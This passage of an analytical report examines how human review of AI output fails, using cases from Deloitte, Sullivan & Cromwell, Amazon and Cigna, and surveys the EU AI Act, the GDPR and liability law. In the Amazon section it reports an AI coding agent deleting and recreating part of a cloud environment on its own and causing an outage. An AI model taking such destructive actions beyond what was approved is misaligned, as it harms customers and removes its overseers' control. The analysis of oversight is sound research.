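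The observers logged 33 interactions. The teams accepted one output unchanged and modified five, and the observers recorded no decision for the other 27. The teams may still have read those 27 outputs, since people may have decided privately at their own screens or the observers may have fallen behind.

One team of participants said it had "no time to consume AI generated results", and two admitted that they had pressed on instead of vetting the work. Claude drafted a summary of hypotheses for another team, but it used so many unexplained acronyms that other members struggled to follow it. About half an hour in, one team stopped using AI to design its experiment. The researchers judged that a wrong output would be hardest to recover from at the design stage.

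Sankaran and Banerjee suggest that when each person works privately with an AI, colleagues can't see what still needs checking or share the checking. They treat this explanation as a hypothesis because the sprint had no comparison group working without AI, and almost any team would cut corners if it had to write a paper in 100 minutes. When asked what they would change, all three teams wanted to go through the stages one at a time instead of working in parallel, and none wanted a stronger model. Working that way would probably have meant producing less.

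## Documented failures of review

A few failures of review are public in enough detail to trace from the draft to the consequences. This section covers five cases, one from software (a set of outages at Amazon) and four from consulting, law and health insurance.

Some reviews failed because reviewers didn't have enough hours to check everything properly, and others because reviewers had the time but were careless. Hiring more reviewers or accepting less work would help only with overload. A rough test for overload is to multiply the number of items by the time a proper check takes, then compare the result with the hours reviewers had. By that test, several famous AI failures look like carelessness, because each involved a single document.

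### Deloitte's report on welfare compliance

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the system it uses to enforce the obligations of people on welfare. The contract was worth about A$440,000. Deloitte's final report, dated July 4, 2025, cited books and articles that don't exist.

Deloitte explained how this happened in a letter released in the Department of Finance's *FOI 25-26/084* (2025). The employment department had agreed to the use of AI only to analyse the system's code. At the end of the project, Deloitte's staff also used AI tools to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. As HRD's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse* points out, the department's approval didn't cover this. The staff gave the tools a full list of sources, but the tools still returned false references.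 Nobody checked the result closely enough, perhaps because formatting footnotes seems less risky than analysing code.

Deloitte's own staff should have been the first to catch the errors. Everyone on the team had been trained to check AI output against the source materials. In a letter dated September 2, Deloitte maintained that staff had reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. In October, Deloitte (2025) apologised, and its chief executive accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Both accounts could be true if someone read the citations for style but never looked up the sources.

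The client may also have had a chance to catch the invented works. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents Released Under FOI* (2025) shows that an official sent Deloitte twelve corrections three days before the report's date, nine about broken links in the footnotes and three about page numbers. If the invented works were already in that draft, the official checked the footnotes closely enough to find a stray space in a web address but didn't notice that some of the books didn't exist. Recognising a suspicious title takes some knowledge of the field, unlike testing a link.

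Chris Rudge, a welfare academic at the University of Sydney, told the Australian Financial Review that he had no doubt the cited works were fake because he knew his colleagues' research, according to Accounting Times' *Partner responsible for Deloitte AI bungle reportedly leaving the firm* (2025). When the newspaper ran the story on August 22, Deloitte assured the department that the errors affected only the footnotes and reference list. Five days later the department forwarded another query from the newspaper, this time about a quotation attributed to a judge. Deloitte had misspelled the judge's name and cited paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs.

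In a draft statement to the press, Deloitte described the problem as "a few titles" that did not fully match their sources. The department then checked the references one by one. The department's list for one of the two documents Deloitte delivered has 45 entries, 13 of them marked for review. The department couldn't find four of the sources, and other entries had errors such as a wrong date, the wrong parliamentary committee or swapped authors' first names.

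Deloitte's first corrections raised further doubt about the report's evidence. Deloitte had cited one of the invented books in six places, with six different page ranges, and it replaced all six citations with the same real chapter and no page numbers. Rudge similarly complained that the reissued report replaced a single fake reference with several real ones. He suspected that the claims had never been based on particular evidence. Deloitte insisted that its findings and recommendations were unaffected.

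Deloitte repaid A$97,587, about 22% of the fee. CFO Dive reports that the department confirmed the refund. Taxpayers paid the rest of the fee and for the time officials spent on checking and correspondence. By December 2025, the responsible partner was reportedly leaving the firm, and the finance department was reviewing Deloitte's place on the list of approved government suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

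Deloitte's handling of the discovery caused some of the damage. It told the finance department that its client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, knew the cause of the errors. In a letter in the client's *Documents released under FOI* (2025), a deputy secretary there replied that "at no point" had Deloitte told the department about the AI. Deloitte withdrew the claim four days later.

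Deloitte's chief risk officer oversaw a new review for the corrected version of the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), and staff checked the citations by hand. That version also needed correcting. The version now on the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' page for the report dates from February 3, 2026.

Deloitte had time to check the report's footnotes, so this wasn't overload in the sense of the formal models. Looking up all of the roughly 140 footnotes would have taken about 12 hours at five minutes each, and the project lasted six months. The last week was busy, with the client's comments due on Wednesday and the final report on Friday, but a firm of Deloitte's size could have found someone for a day and a half.

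### A second report, with the AI disclosed

Deloitte repeated the failure a year later. Western Australia paid it A$166,000 for a cost-benefit analysis of merging three universities, and in October 2026 readers found invented references in that report too. The first complaint was posted on Reddit. Deloitte called the errors minor, and the state told it to fix and reissue the report.

Guardian Australia then checked the arithmetic in the appendix and found that two costs of one possible merger added up to A$659 million, not the A$399 million Deloitte had given (Stanciuc, 2026, *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*). It isn't clear that AI caused this mistake, since people also get sums wrong, but whoever approved the appendix could have found it with a calculator in under a minute.

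The WA government asked for a quick refund and has since suspended Deloitte from its work, according to Cedar News' *Debacle Reported by Deloitte suspended by WA government after AI* (2026). Officials had heard that the errors didn't change the modelling or findings.

Much of the criticism in the first case was about secrecy. This time Deloitte stated in the report that it had used generative AI to gather research, summarise information and proofread. The disclosure may have made readers more suspicious, but it didn't lead anyone at Deloitte to look up the references. The second failure also makes it harder to blame one careless person. After a public apology, a refund and a review led by its chief risk officer, the firm evidently still had no step that reliably stopped false references on every project. Stanciuc notes that Deloitte's rivals KPMG and PwC had similar problems with AI-written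 reports in 2026.

### A law firm's emergency motion

In April 2026, the Wall Street law firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a New York bankruptcy judge for errors in an emergency motion. The firm represented people appointed by British Virgin Islands authorities to oversee assets of the company Prince Group. The motion contained fabricated or incorrect citations and misquoted legal authorities, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026). The firm attributed some of these errors to AI "hallucinations", or plausible inventions by a language model.

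Errors in a Sullivan & Cromwell motion got past both the people who prepared it and the people who reviewed it, even though the firm had the usual safeguards. The Star's *AI 'hallucinations' created errors in court filing, top law firm says* (2026) reports that lawyers had to take a training course before they could use AI tools, and that the course told them to "trust nothing and verify everything". The firm also had a standard review process for filings, which it admitted had missed the errors, according to Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors*.

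Opposing lawyers from Boies Schiller Flexner found inaccurate citations of both regulations and case law in the filing, according to Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*. Bloomberg Law's *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026) describes the letter of apology that Andrew Dietderich, co-head of Sullivan & Cromwell's restructuring group, sent the judge on April 18. The firm should have checked the citations itself, and legal press around the world covered its embarrassing failure to do so.

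Afterwards the firm rechecked all its other filings in the case and found no more errors that it blamed on AI, which suggests that it had enough lawyers to check one motion. But an emergency motion has to be filed quickly, and a deadline can leave too little time to check even a single document. This pressure long predates AI and doesn't depend on the volume of AI output. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, a time limit left people less able to work out the right answer for themselves. But checking whether a court case exists only requires looking it up. If a motion cites 40 cases and each takes three minutes to look up, one person can check them all in two hours.

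The failure was probably carelessness under a deadline, though the public accounts allow a more forgivable explanation. Partners who sign motions have long relied on junior lawyers to read the cases. If a junior lawyer used an AI tool to find some of the cases, the partner may have thought someone had read them when nobody had.

### The outages at Amazon

Amazon's website and shopping app went down for nearly six hours in March 2026. Customers couldn't complete purchases or see prices and account details. The company blamed an erroneous "software code deployment", according to *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, a Financial Times story.

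The Financial Times had obtained an internal Amazon email and a briefing note for a meeting of engineers. The note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that one fault affected many systems or customers, and linked the trend to "Gen-AI assisted changes". The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* repeats these phrases. The Financial Times also reported a new rule requiring a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change by a junior or mid-level engineer.

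Amazon disputed most of this. It told Fortune (2026) that only one of the incidents discussed at the meeting was related to AI, that none involved AI-written code, and that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior approval for AI-assisted changes. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports that Amazon attributed the AI-related incident to an engineer acting on inaccurate information.

The two accounts differ less about the cause than they seem to. An engineer who asks an AI tool how to change a setting, and then types in what it suggests, has made an AI-assisted change without any AI-written code. If something like this happened, a reviewer looking for machine-written code would have missed it, and only the engineer would have been in a position to question the advice. The accounts contradict each other about the sign-off rule, so the case can't serve as evidence that Amazon adopted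 one. Legal Insurrection's blog post *Amazon Implements 90-Day Code Safety Reset after AI-Related Incidents* also describes a temporary "code safety reset".

In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro, acting by itself, reportedly took down part of Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, for 13 hours by "deleting and then recreating" part of its environment. Tech Brew's *a vibe check for ai coding* (2026) summarises the Financial Times' reporting and Amazon's reply that people, not the AI, were to blame.

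PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* adds that Amazon called the two December outages "extremely limited". One affected a single service in parts of mainland China, and the other apparently affected nothing that customers would see. Amazon has tended to treat such incidents as a matter of access, in other words of what the tool had permission to do. That is a fair point as far as it goes. Once an agent has deleted something, a review of its work comes too late, so either someone must approve the deletion first or the agent must lack the power to make it. But someone at Amazon also decided how much access to give it. (The much larger outage of October 2025, which took down Fortnite and Reddit, had nothing to do with AI coding tools.)

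The March outage affected shoppers as well as Amazon, which lost the use of its shop for most of a working day. People cite this case more often than the other four to show the dangers of fast AI coding, but it is the weakest evidence of the five because whether review failed due to volume is unknown. The "trend of incidents" could have come from reviewers overwhelmed by AI-assisted changes, or from a few engineers who trusted bad advice when the workload was light. Telling which would require knowing how many changes each reviewer handled and whether anyone had read the faulty ones.

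### Cigna's denials in bulk

The clearest case of review failing under high volume predates coding agents and may not have involved AI. The US health insurer Cigna used a program called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") to identify claims in which the treatment didn't meet Cigna's requirements for the patient's diagnosis. Cigna's doctors then signed off on the denials. In March 2023, the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that they did so without opening patients' files, citing company documents and interviews with former officials.

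According to ProPublica figures repeated in the *Third Amended Complaint* (2024), filed by patients who sued Cigna, the company's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours in total. At five minutes each, the reviews would have taken 25,000 hours, which is more than 70 doctors working full time for the two months.

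The doctors could not have closed that gap by taking more care, because opening every file would only have held up the queue. In this sense they were overloaded, but Cigna decided both how many claims to send through the program and how many doctors would approve the results. It looks like a review process that was never meant to involve reading the files, rather than one that failed under pressure.

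The average time per claim can mislead, since a doctor who approves a batch with one click spends almost no time on each claim in it. A doctor who had studied the program's rule and was satisfied that it fitted the claims could reasonably apply it to thousands of them. Romanchuk and Bondar's suggestion that someone should answer for a whole batch relies on the same idea. Batch approval works only if the approver has examined the rule or a sample of the cases and nothing in a patient's file could change the answer, but whether a treatment was medically necessary often depends on the patient.

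Cigna rejects the whole description. It says the process speeds up payments to doctors for common and relatively cheap tests and treatments, that it is "not powered by AI or an algorithm", and that other insurers and government health programmes have long used similar reviews (InsuranceNewsNet, *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*). When it asked a court to dismiss the patients' suit, it called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory" (InsuranceNewsNet, *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*). Cigna may be right that PxDx is too simple to count as AI, but the doctors would be in the same position whatever produced the list, and a more capable system could produce longer lists for decisions that are harder to check.

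Patients received bills they hadn't expected. Healthcare Dive reports that ProPublica's story led to inquiries by a committee of the US House of Representatives and by state and federal regulators. The lawsuits have moved slowly. A patient in Connecticut withdrew hers in November 2023. In California, the patients argue that Cigna's policies promised a decision by a medical director, and that the directors were not really involved. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports a partial victory for the company, but NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025) describes the federal court's decision on March 31, 2025 to let the class action proceed. That decision lets the patients try to prove their allegations but does not determine whether they are true. Cigna responded publicly by defending the process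 rather than changing it.

### Why known cases can't give a failure rate

Counting cases like these is a poor way to estimate how often review fails. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 motions written with AI, and the public learns of ten with invented citations. If opponents and judges notice half of the motions with invented citations, there were 20, and review failed in one filing out of 500. If they notice only one in fifty, there were 500, and review failed in one filing out of 20. The number of known cases could also rise just because more people had started looking for them.

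Successful checks are even less visible. Deloitte's reviewers corrected some of the AI's errors in the welfare report, but people outside the firm know this only because the reviewers missed others, which led to a letter to the finance department and news coverage.

The known cases also come disproportionately from work that outsiders can check. Opposing lawyers are paid to find faults in a motion, any academic can read a published government report, and customers notice when a large shop goes offline. Outsiders rarely see a forecast that an AI wrote for an internal meeting. Invented references are probably overrepresented too, because an outsider can prove in minutes that a book doesn't exist. A poor argument with genuine footnotes is harder to expose. Deloitte also cited a real article by the legal scholar Terry Carney under the wrong title, and the newspaper suggested in its query that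 Carney had argued against the approach the article was cited to support. Deloitte dismissed the conflict as "largely academic", and nobody has settled the point.

Three of the five cases look like carelessness, one can't be classified, and only Cigna's clearly involved more items than people could read. But carelessness with one prominent document is more likely to make the news than overload, which tends to cause many small errors that nobody connects. Cigna's process had affected hundreds of thousands of claims, yet it came to light only through leaked documents. The shortage of famous overload cases is therefore weak evidence that overload does little harm.

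The employment department's list comes closer to a measurement, because officials checked the references whether or not anyone had complained about them. They queried 29% of the entries in one document. That rate can't be generalized to other consulting reports, because the department checked this one only after a newspaper had found fake references in it. To learn its own error rate, a company would have to take a random sample of all its approved work and recheck it against the sources.

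## What law and professional rules demand of the human reviewer

Obligations older than generative AI cover most of what companies now produce with it. For example, Deloitte had a contract with its client, Sullivan & Cromwell's lawyers owed duties to the court, and Cigna's patients argue that their policies promised them a medical director's decision. Special rules on human review apply mainly where AI helps decide something important about a person, such as whether they get a loan.

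### Ordinary law covers most AI output

The EU's AI Act and its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs personal data, contain detailed rules of this kind. The table shows which common outputs these rules cover.

| AI output | AI Act's human oversight rules | GDPR's rule on automated decisions | Other main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code for an internal tool | No | No | Reasonable care, contracts |
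| Report for a client | No | No | Contract, professional care |
| Court filing by a law firm | No | No | Duties to the court and the client |
| Customer-service chatbot's answer | No | Rarely | Contract, care in giving information |
| Ranking of job applicants | Yes, from December 2027 | If it settles who gets rejected | Discrimination law |
| Refusal of a consumer loan | Yes, from December 2027 | If no person really decides | Consumer credit law |

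Whether the EU AI Act's oversight rules apply depends more on how a system is used than on its technology. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* contrasts a chatbot that answers employees' general questions with a system that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. The same language model could do both. If a company uses a coding agent to build an AI recruitment system, the oversight rules will cover the people who supervise the finished system, not the engineers who reviewed its code.

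Where no special rules apply, an injured party usually has to show that the company broke a contract or failed to take reasonable care. Employers are normally liable for harm their staff carelessly cause at work, so a customer would sue the company rather than the engineer who approved a change. In many countries the engineer could also be liable, but is more likely to get a bad appraisal or be dismissed.

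US courts sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. Skipping a precaution is careless if

cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the harm

In the earlier example, a $60 check would prevent $200 of expected harm. Skipping it would be careless even if three-quarters of the harm fell on outsiders, because the formula counts everyone's losses. The company couldn't excuse itself just by showing that its competitors also approve work unread. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held tugboat owners responsible for lacking radios that would have warned of a storm, although carrying radios was not yet the custom. But under the formula, a company need not make checks that cost more than the harm they prevent, so reasonable care doesn't always require someone to read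 every line.

A company can be liable for AI output that no employee saw. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that travellers could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards, which the airline's policy didn't allow. By the tribunal's summary, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded C$812.02 including interest and fees. A small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, but the tribunal's reasoning was ordinary. It held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether a chatbot or a fixed page provides it.

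### Professionals who sign

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies existing rules of professional conduct to lawyers' use of generative AI. A lawyer who relies on AI output without enough independent verification may breach the duty of competence, and how much is enough depends on the tool and the task.

In one of the opinion's examples, a lawyer uses AI to summarise a large set of long contracts. The lawyer need not read them all if an earlier test on a smaller set, checked by hand, showed that the tool's summaries were accurate. The standard is stricter for court filings, where the lawyer must review the AI's analysis and citations and correct any errors before submission. Managing lawyers must also set clear policies on AI and supervise the people who use it.

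The opinion is advisory, since state courts and bars discipline lawyers, but the rules of US federal courts bind anyone who files there. Under those rules, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal and factual claims rest on a reasonable inquiry. If the lawyer breaks this rule, the firm normally shares the responsibility. A deadline can affect what counts as reasonable, but it would hardly excuse failing to check whether a case exists.

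Company executives sign for work they couldn't have checked themselves. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and finance chief of a company listed in the US must certify that they have reviewed each annual and quarterly report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no materially untrue statement. An executive who knows little could sign that truthfully, so both must also certify that they are responsible for the company's controls over its disclosures and have evaluated whether those controls work. As in the contract example, where the lawyer's confidence comes from having tested the tool, the person who signs can rely on work they haven't read if they have good evidence that the process behind it is sound.

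### The EU AI Act

The AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, which develops an AI system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Its oversight rules apply only to "high-risk" systems, which the European Commission once estimated at 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market.

Article 14 is mainly about design. According to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people in charge of oversight must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

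The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the deployer's duties. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. It must also monitor the system, suspend its use if the system may present a serious risk, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. IAPP warns that many companies point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight. A chart can show who has authority, but little about whether those people are competent or supported.

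Neither article applies yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026) and postponed the part of the Act that contains both (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

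Lawmakers postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. A provider that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the Act. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. Companies therefore still have little official detail on what effective oversight involves.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) explains that the awareness requirement falls on the provider, even though automation bias occurs among the deployer's staff and depends partly on how the deployer organises their work. The provider can put a warning on the screen, but it doesn't decide how many cases each reviewer gets.

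Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that the requirement would be easy to enforce. To prove that bias affected a decision, a regulator would need to know what an unbiased reviewer would have decided, and many decisions have no agreed right answer. They propose that the standards refer to current research on automation bias. During the drafting, the European Parliament warned that a human in the loop isn't feasible in all cases, and that people who rely on AI miss chances to gain experience. The final Act's introductory text leaves this warning out.

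### When a review counts under the GDPR

The GDPR, which already applies, comes closer to testing whether review is real. Article 22 prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation, or made with the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand that a human intervene and contest the decision themselves.

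Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a company cannot escape Article 22's prohibition just by having an employee click "confirm". *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), quotes the guidelines' test, which requires oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture" and the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. If someone routinely applies the system's results without influencing them, the decision still counts as solely automated. A company that depends on such review risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

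The AEPD adds practical tests. Reviewers need relevant training, all the information behind each decision, enough time to review it and a chance to step in before it takes effect. They also need independence, which they lack if the company limits how many decisions they may dispute or penalises them for disputing any.

The best-known ruling on Article 22 is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the EU's highest court, the CJEU. It is usually called SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA for the data behind her credit score. The agency gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but refused to reveal how it weighted the data, citing trade secrecy. It said its clients made the actual decisions.

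The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, companies could get around Article 22 by splitting the work between them. The applicant might then never get an explanation, because SCHUFA wouldn't have to give one and the bank couldn't, since it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

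The ruling doesn't define meaningful human involvement, and it concerns a score that one company sends to another. It doesn't settle what happens when a company's own staff nearly always follow its own system. How often they overrule the system is ambiguous evidence. Suppose a system is right 98% of the time. In 1,000 decisions, a careful reviewer who catches half of the errors and raises no false alarms overrules it ten times, while one who approves everything never does. A regulator couldn't conclude much from an override rate of 1%, but it would be suspicious if staff never overruled the system in thousands of decisions.

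Article 22 may become weaker. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that a European Commission proposal would turn the article's prohibition into a permission with conditions. The proposal would also let companies treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. An early compromise draft by national governments appeared to drop these changes, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The governments agreed on their negotiating position in October, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced, but this doesn't change the law.

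### Minimum times and maximum caseloads

Article 14, Article 26 and Article 22 set no minimum time per item and no maximum number of items per reviewer. The only number in Article 14 applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. But a second person adds little if both have only a few seconds to check the match.

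A regulator could argue that the "necessary support" in Article 26 includes time, but the same article preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. The AEPD is more explicit, giving the example of someone who must oversee decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages each every day. That is about 21 pages a minute over an eight-hour day, and the AEPD says it would generally not be feasible. This is guidance rather than a binding limit, and most real caseloads will be much less extreme. But it means a company can fail the test through workload alone, even if its reviewer is qualified and conscientious.

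At least one other field has binding limits on a reviewer's workload. Under US federal rules for medical laboratories, a person who screens slides by eye for signs of cancer may examine at most 100 in 24 hours and must spread them over at least eight hours of work. That allows almost five minutes per slide. The rules also forbid laboratories from using the maximum as a performance target. A fixed number would suit pull requests less well, because they can be one line long or ten thousand. Still, the example shows that lawmakers can limit workload directly instead of only requiring competence.

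### Where the blame goes

Philosophers and social scientists worried about accountability for automated systems long before companies had coding agents. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they can foresee and control what it does. When a machine learns from experience, its maker and operator may be unable to do either, so it may not be fair to blame anyone for the harm it causes. The responsibility vacuum, by contrast, can arise even with perfectly predictable software if the person approving a change has no time to understand it.

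Matthias's argument is less convincing for a company that deploys AI at scale. The company can't foresee which of an agent's next 10,000 changes will be faulty, but if about 1% usually are, it can expect around 100 faults. It can therefore fairly be held responsible for deciding to release the changes unread. But there is still no one who can explain why a particular change went wrong.

When there is a gap like this, people often blame whoever was closest. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. In Naito's summary, the operator absorbs responsibility without keeping meaningful control. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. The pilots received much of the blame,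 although automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

It is unfair to blame a reviewer for missing an AI error if they had only ninety seconds to check a thousand lines of code. Reviewers should be held to account only if they had enough time, information and authority to do the check properly. For example, it is fair to hold the people responsible for Deloitte's references to account if they had time to look them up.

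In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't perform the oversight expected of them, and that the policies then do harm by making flawed systems seem acceptable. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the economist Johannes Walter makes a related complaint that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea.

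Green's criticism can hold even if reviewers catch most faults. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, people found about two-thirds of the faults in unfamiliar code. A reviewer who did as well at work would let through about a third of the faults. But if the promise of review persuades a company to release more than three times as much AI output, more faults get through than if it had released the original amount without review. The criticism therefore depends on how much more AI a company uses because a person signs off, and Green's study doesn't measure this for companies.

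Green proposes replacing human oversight with institutional oversight. According to *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an institution would have to justify its use of an AI system and evaluate it, and the proposal would then need democratic review and approval. Companies have no equivalent of the democratic step, though a board or regulator could play part of that role. Companies could easily adopt the first step. Before relying on review as a safeguard, a company could test whether its reviewers catch errors at the speed it expects of them.

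### What the company's liability leaves open

People often answer these worries by pointing out that the company remains liable whatever its reviewers understood, which is mostly right as far as compensation goes. Moffatt didn't need to find an employee who had approved the chatbot's answer, and a client whose contract was broken doesn't need to know who read the report. Making the company pay also gives it a reason to supervise its AI, which it can do more effectively than any one reviewer.

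But the company pays only for harm that someone discovers, traces to it and pursues. Suppose a chatbot's mistake costs 10,000 customers $200 each, or $2 million in total. If 1% of them claim successfully, the company pays $20,000. Hand's formula would have justified a $100,000 check to prevent the mistake, yet the company saved money by skipping it. Regulators and class actions can narrow the gap between the harm and what the company pays, but contracts that cap a supplier's liability can widen it.

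A company's liability to outsiders also doesn't protect the reviewer. The company can compensate a customer and then dismiss the person who approved the change, even though the company set that person's workload. Accountability also includes explaining the output, but a company can settle a dispute without anyone finding out what went wrong.

Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* gives an economic reason why explanation falls behind. One more AI output costs very little, but answering for a disputed one usually requires a person to examine that case. Suppose an automated decision costs ten cents, 2% of decisions are disputed, and each dispute takes a person two hours. With 1,000 decisions, the company spends $100 on producing them, and the disputes take 40 hours. With 100,000, it spends $10,000, and the disputes take 4,000 hours. That is about two people's work for a year,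 and the company can either hire those people or make disputes harder to bring.

The essay calls the growing gap between what AI does and what institutions can govern the "accountability lag". It proposes judging this lag by "accountability elasticity", which is how much the capacity to explain, intervene, hear challenges and correct mistakes grows as the system's output grows. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests rose by 210% and the number of reviewers by 50%. If the number of reviewers fully measured that capacity, the elasticity would be about 0.24. It is only a crude measure, because one senior engineer with the power to stop a release may matter more than ten reviewers without it.

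The essay is an argument rather than a study, and the lag it describes isn't inevitable. If the number of decisions rises a hundredfold while the share that leads to disputes falls to a hundredth of what it was, the number of disputes stays the same. Many disputes may also have a single cause, such as a wrong rule that the system applied to thousands of customers. The company could then resolve them all together, if someone there understands the system well enough to find the rule.

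## Choosing what people review: risk tiers, samples and limits on volume

A company that can't read everything its AI produces can sort the outputs by risk and read the riskiest, check a random sample, or limit how much work enters the queue. Under each approach, some output goes unread or never gets made. This was already happening at the company He and colleagues studied, but individual reviewers there seem to have made many of the decisions themselves, one pull request at a time. The evidence on risk tiers comes mainly from software. Sampling has its best record in law, and the most public trial of volume limits has been in scientific publishing.

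### Sorting by possible harm

Risk tiering means sorting outputs by the harm an error could do and giving each tier a different depth of review. The tier should depend on how bad an error would be, how many people or systems it would reach, and whether anyone could undo it. A wrong label on an internal dashboard might confuse twenty people for an hour. A mistake in the code that charges customers' cards could reach all of them overnight, though refunds would repair most of the damage. A script that deletes old records might be only five lines long, but nobody can undo the deletions if the backup is gone too. The script therefore needs review before it runs, while the label can be checked after release.

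Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, told Kerner that he would sort changes by how they could fail and how far the damage would spread, regardless of who wrote them. Changes to payments, access rights, database structure or interfaces that several systems share would go to an engineer who owns that area.

Reviewers already seem to sort changes in much the same way. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 people with code review experience how likely they would be to accept various changes without further explanation if the automated checks had passed. The table shows how many answered likely or very likely.

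| Type of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86% | 74% |
| Documentation | 85% | 67% |
| Added tests | 79% | 62% |
| Refactoring | 52% | 20% |
| Performance | 23% | 12% |
| Timing of parallel tasks | 12% | 11% |
| Complex new feature | 12% | 8% |
| Login and security | 8% | 5% |

The gap is widest for refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does. Automated checks may not reveal whether the behaviour stayed the same, and respondents trusted AI much less than people to preserve it. The survey always asked about AI-written changes second, and in slightly different words, so it may exaggerate the gaps. But the order of the risks is nearly the same in both columns, which suggests that a company could get its reviewers to agree on most of the classes.

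The same idea could also apply outside software. Ghani, an accounting manager at the telecoms company Ooredoo Qatar, proposes it for reconciliation, the task of matching payments to invoices. The system lets high-confidence matches through and holds items it can't match for a person. Staff look for errors among the accepted matches afterwards. A person always reviews reports that managers will use for decisions and checks their sources. Ghani reports no results, and the approach relies on the system's own confidence. If the system matches a payment to the wrong invoice with high confidence, only the later check can catch the error.

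### Who sets the class, and what mistakes cost

At CodeRabbit, engineers apparently decide for themselves whether a change needs a reviewer. The company tracks the faults each engineer introduces, and those who release risky changes without asking for a review must have their changes reviewed until their record improves. This system takes little effort to run, but it leaves the decision to the person who most wants to avoid the wait, and engineers lose that choice only after somebody has found the faults.

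Written rules are harder to bend. For example, a company can require review for anything in the billing folder. But a change to a shared date function may also break billing, and a rule based on folders would miss it. An AI model could judge each change by its content, but it would make its own mistakes. People could judge the changes instead, but that would use up the time the company was trying to save. Naito sees this dilemma as a reason not to sort by content at all.

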